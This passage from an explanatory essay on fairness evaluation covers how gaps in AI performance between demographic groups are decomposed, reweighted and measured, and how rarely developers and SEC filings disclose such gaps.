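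The researchers repeated the analysis on 139 selections of patients from the same data. At least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 selections with ordinary linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pre-trained model. Most of these reversals could have been noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Outright contradictions were therefore uncommon, but more flexible models did not eliminate them.

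Statisticians have proposed several compromises. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists the average of the two groups' results, weights based on the groups' sizes, and a single regression on everybody's data. Each gives one answer, but someone still has to choose among them. An average can also hide a contradiction. In the example of short and long questions, the average effect of the mix is zero, which makes question length look irrelevant even though it strongly affects both groups.

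Quintero and colleagues advise researchers always to report both versions, but they doubt that the two always correspond to different practical questions. That doubt is reasonable in their hospital example. With software, a planned repair usually makes one version more useful, but an evaluator who reports only that version should name the planned repair.

### Why the best possible predictor can score unequally

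Pfohl and colleagues studied programs that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. They define the best possible predictor as one that outputs the true probability of the outcome, given the information it receives. Its measured performance can still differ between groups, because uncertain cases can be more common in one group than another.

*Covariate shift* means that some inputs are more common in one group than another, but the same input implies the same chance of the outcome in every group. Suppose that, in both groups, 5% of people with a low blood reading have a disease, as do 60% of people with a high reading. The most accurate program classifies everyone with a low reading as healthy and everyone with a high reading as sick, so it is right for 95% of people with low readings and 60% of people with high ones. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B have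 high readings, its accuracy is 88% for A and 74% for B. No program can do better with that reading alone, though a second blood test might help.

*Outcome shift* means that the same recorded information goes with a different risk in each group. For example, two groups of patients may have the same recorded coughs, but many people in one group used to work with asbestos and their records don't show it. The program will then underestimate the risk in that group and overestimate it in the other. Here the program can be improved by adding patients' past work to the records or, less precisely, by including each patient's group as an input.

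*Label shift* means that a condition is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it. Suppose a program detects 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups. Half of group A is sick, so out of 100 people the program correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 5, and 90% of its positive results are right. Only a tenth of group B is sick, so out of 100 people it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags 9, and half of its positive results are right. An auditor will therefore find a large gap when comparing how often positive results are right, but no gap when comparing the share of sick people the program misses.

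If the same program were given each patient's group, its probabilities would be more accurate, but at a fixed threshold it would miss more of the sick patients in group B. Chest X-ray software can miss more sick young people in the same way. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the other inputs reveal the group, the best predictor behaves as if it had been given the group.

This analysis doesn't excuse every gap in a medical program, because it assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct and that the data represent the patients the program will serve. The recorded outcomes are wrong if doctors overlook a disease in women, and the data are unrepresentative if a hospital admits only the sickest members of one group.

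### Reweighted evaluation and its blind spot

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a reweighted evaluation to the ordinary results by group. The evaluator picks a factor that may explain the gap, such as the difficulty of requests, then weights the cases in the whole population so that the factor is distributed as it is in one group. The evaluator then compares the weighted result with that group's actual score.

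The original version of the imaginary system treats similar requests the same way, whichever group they come from. If groups A and B each make 100 requests, 120 of the 200 are easy and 80 are hard. To imitate B's mix of 40% easy and 60% hard, the evaluator counts each easy request as two-thirds of a request and each hard one as one and a half. The reweighted success rate is 72%, the same as B's actual rate, so the difference in difficulty accounts for the whole gap.

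In the version that treats group B worse, B's real rate is 66%, and the reweighted rate for the whole population is 67.5%. The method detects the unequal treatment but understates it, showing a difference of only 1.5 points when B would gain 6 points if the system treated it like A. Because 60 of the 80 hard requests in the population come from B, the method mostly compares B with itself. It is good for testing whether a factor explains a gap, but comparing the groups directly is better for measuring what remains.

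For a program that isn't given a person's group, matching on the input information removes the gap under covariate shift, and matching on the true outcome removes it under label shift. Neither removes it under outcome shift. Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. When a program predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, differences in the input information explained much of the gap in performance. When it predicted who had public health insurance, they generally did not, and adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests the same input information went with different chances of having public insurance in different groups.

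The researchers warn that the method can mislead if the model is poor. A model can be bad at a certain kind of case for everybody. If one group has more of those cases, matching on the kind of case makes the gap disappear, and the model seems not to have caused it.

The imaginary system succeeds on 60% of hard requests from either group, and the reweighted evaluation shows no unequal treatment. Suppose that a better system could succeed on 85% of them. Group A's overall rate would rise from 84% to 89%, and group B's from 72% to 87%, so the gap would shrink from 12 points to 2. The developer could therefore have removed 10 of the 12 points, even though the mix of requests accounted for the whole gap.

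This can easily happen, because developers tend to have less data on requests that are common only in a small group. Reweighting the test results cannot reveal it. The evaluator has to find out whether better results are possible, for example by training the model on more of the hard cases, trying a competitor's system or giving the same cases to human experts.

### Like inputs, or people as they come

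All these methods require someone to decide what to hold fixed. Pfohl and colleagues recommend basing that choice on knowledge of how the data arose, because a confounder and a mediator can produce identical numbers. People also disagree about what is fair to hold fixed, and more knowledge of the data will not resolve that disagreement.

On one view, a system should be judged on comparable inputs, because developers control their software but not a user's microphone or choice of subject. If two people submit equally clear recordings of the same words and one gets a worse transcript, the software is responsible. Without this standard, a company's results depend on who happens to be in the test, and critics could blame the company for errors caused by the recording equipment.

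On the other view, a system should work for people as they are. People dictate messages in their own dialect, on their own phones. Developers choose whose speech to collect for training, and they sell the product to everyone. An evaluator who controls for dialect may find that speech software works equally well for Black and white speakers who talk alike, but that doesn't help a Black speaker who talks differently.

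Neither view works if taken to the extreme. A program that receives the same picture or recording for two people, and nothing else, cannot treat them differently, so a strict enough demand for like inputs would excuse almost any face or speech recognition system. But if a system is responsible for every result people get in actual use, its developer is to blame even when someone covers the microphone with a hand.

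Which comparison is better depends on the decision. An engineer looking for a fault should compare similar inputs that differ in one respect at a time, as in the tests of speech software on identical phrases. A hospital deciding whether to introduce a program needs to know how well it will work for the hospital's own patients, with its own equipment. To the hospital, a gap caused by patients' ages or old scanners matters as much as one caused by the software.

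Discrimination law can require both comparing groups of people as they are and testing the effect of one factor at a time. The group comparison shows whether a practice puts a group at a disadvantage. If the question is whether skin colour or a pair of glasses caused one student's trouble, it is easier to answer by changing one thing at a time.

The source of a difference between groups also matters. Microphones of unequal quality are a flaw in the test if the researchers chose them, but the test should include them if they are the ones people own or the ones the company sells with its software.

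It often helps to ask who could change each factor that contributes to a gap. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) sets out conditions under which the parts of a decomposition can be read as the effects of an intervention, such as giving two groups the same distribution of some characteristic. Suppose that a dictation program gets 10% of group A's words wrong and 20% of group B's, and that giving group B the same microphones as group A would reduce its rate to 16%. An employer who supplies the equipment can remove 4 of the 10 points by buying those microphones. Removing the other 6 would require better software or a change in how group B speaks.

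An evaluator who reports both 10 and 6 therefore gives more useful information than one who reports only one of them. The adjusted figure should come with a list of what the evaluator held fixed, so that readers can decide whether they agree with those choices.

### Missing and inferred group labels

Companies and outsiders tend to have different parts of the evidence. A company has records of what real users asked and what they did next, while outsiders usually have to build a test set or recruit volunteers.

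Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them. Companies often don't ask users about their race or disability, and users may have good reasons not to say. Evaluators then have to guess or use a substitute, as NIST did with country of birth.

Guessing which group people belong to can make the measured gap too large or too small. Suppose two groups are equally large, a system's error rates are 20% for one and 10% for the other, and software guesses group membership wrongly for one person in five. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the system's errors, the measured error rates will be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18% and 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%, so the measured gap will be 6 points instead of 10.

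But wrong guesses about who belongs to a group are often related to the system's errors. If software identifies speakers of African American English by their pronunciation, it will miss those who use few features of the dialect, who are probably the ones speech recognition transcribes most accurately. The error rate will be higher for the speakers the software identifies than for the group as a whole, so the gap will look too large.

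Another approach is to search for badly served groups without any labels. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) did this for software that looks for an enlarged heart, and found larger gaps between the groups it discovered than between groups defined by the patients' records. Across the discovered groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. The share of patients with the condition also ranged from 8% to 61%, which could explain part of the variation in accuracy. The paper argues that it cannot explain all of the variation in performance, because the share of sick patients the software detected ranged from 10% to 98%, and this measure does not depend directly on how common the condition is.

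In the group where the software detected 98% of the sick patients, it also labelled more than 98% of the healthy ones sick. Its threshold may simply have been wrong for those patients. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across groups. This is better evidence that the software was worse at telling sick from healthy patients in some groups, but a group's AUC can also be lower because its cases are harder. A group that only software can define may be useful to engineers, but patients may not be able to tell whether they belong to it.

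Companies could let outsiders check their conclusions without releasing private records. To decompose the 18-point gap, outsiders need only six numbers: each group's share of easy requests, and the system's success rate for each group on easy and on hard requests. For large groups, none of these numbers identifies a user. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's definition of a hard request.

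### What companies disclose

Developers often don't publish even a simple comparison of how well their models work for different groups. Reuel and colleagues examined reports released with 186 general-purpose AI models and found no evaluation of performance gaps between groups for 121 of them (65%). University reports covered these gaps in more detail than company reports, scoring an average of 1.62 out of 3 compared with 0.70, although universities released few of the models.

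Outside researchers partly make up for this. They produced 386 of the 610 evaluations of performance gaps in the dataset. The dataset also counted developers' reports that contained no such evaluations.

A developer may test for gaps and keep the results private. The researchers interviewed ten people from organisations that build models, and one said that social-impact evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies focus on offensive output because it can damage their reputation more than performance gaps can. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but the answers are consistent with the published reports, half of which included some evaluation of sensitive content.

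Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, must tell investors about important risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,229 company filings with 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. In half of these, no company involved had mentioned that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular report.

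One of the incidents was the 2020 finding that speech recognition made more errors for Black speakers. Amazon, Apple, Google's parent company Alphabet and IBM had mentioned no harm from AI in their latest annual reports before the study. Microsoft had warned that its data might contain "biased information", but not that a product might work less well for some groups. None of the five companies mentioned unequal performance in their next quarterly reports, about a month after the study appeared.

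The result depends partly on how the researchers sorted the risks. They put unequal performance and discrimination in separate categories. Another study had found that Microsoft's software read more negative emotions in the faces of Black basketball players than in those of white players. The researchers classed that incident as discrimination, so Microsoft's warning about biased data counted as disclosure. A nearly identical warning did not count for speech recognition. The share of undisclosed incidents fell from 50% to 42% when the researchers sorted the risks into seven broad categories, and to 26% when they accepted a mention of any harm from AI.

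Companies also disclose more than they did. The share of incidents with no mention of the risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, after many companies added warnings about AI to their reports. Most of these warnings are general, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The rules for these filings concern risks that matter to investors, and a speech program that fails some of its users may cost a large company almost nothing. A company that does not mention such failures has therefore not necessarily broken the law. This makes the filings a poor place to look for evidence of unequal performance, and even a complete warning would not give an error rate for any group.
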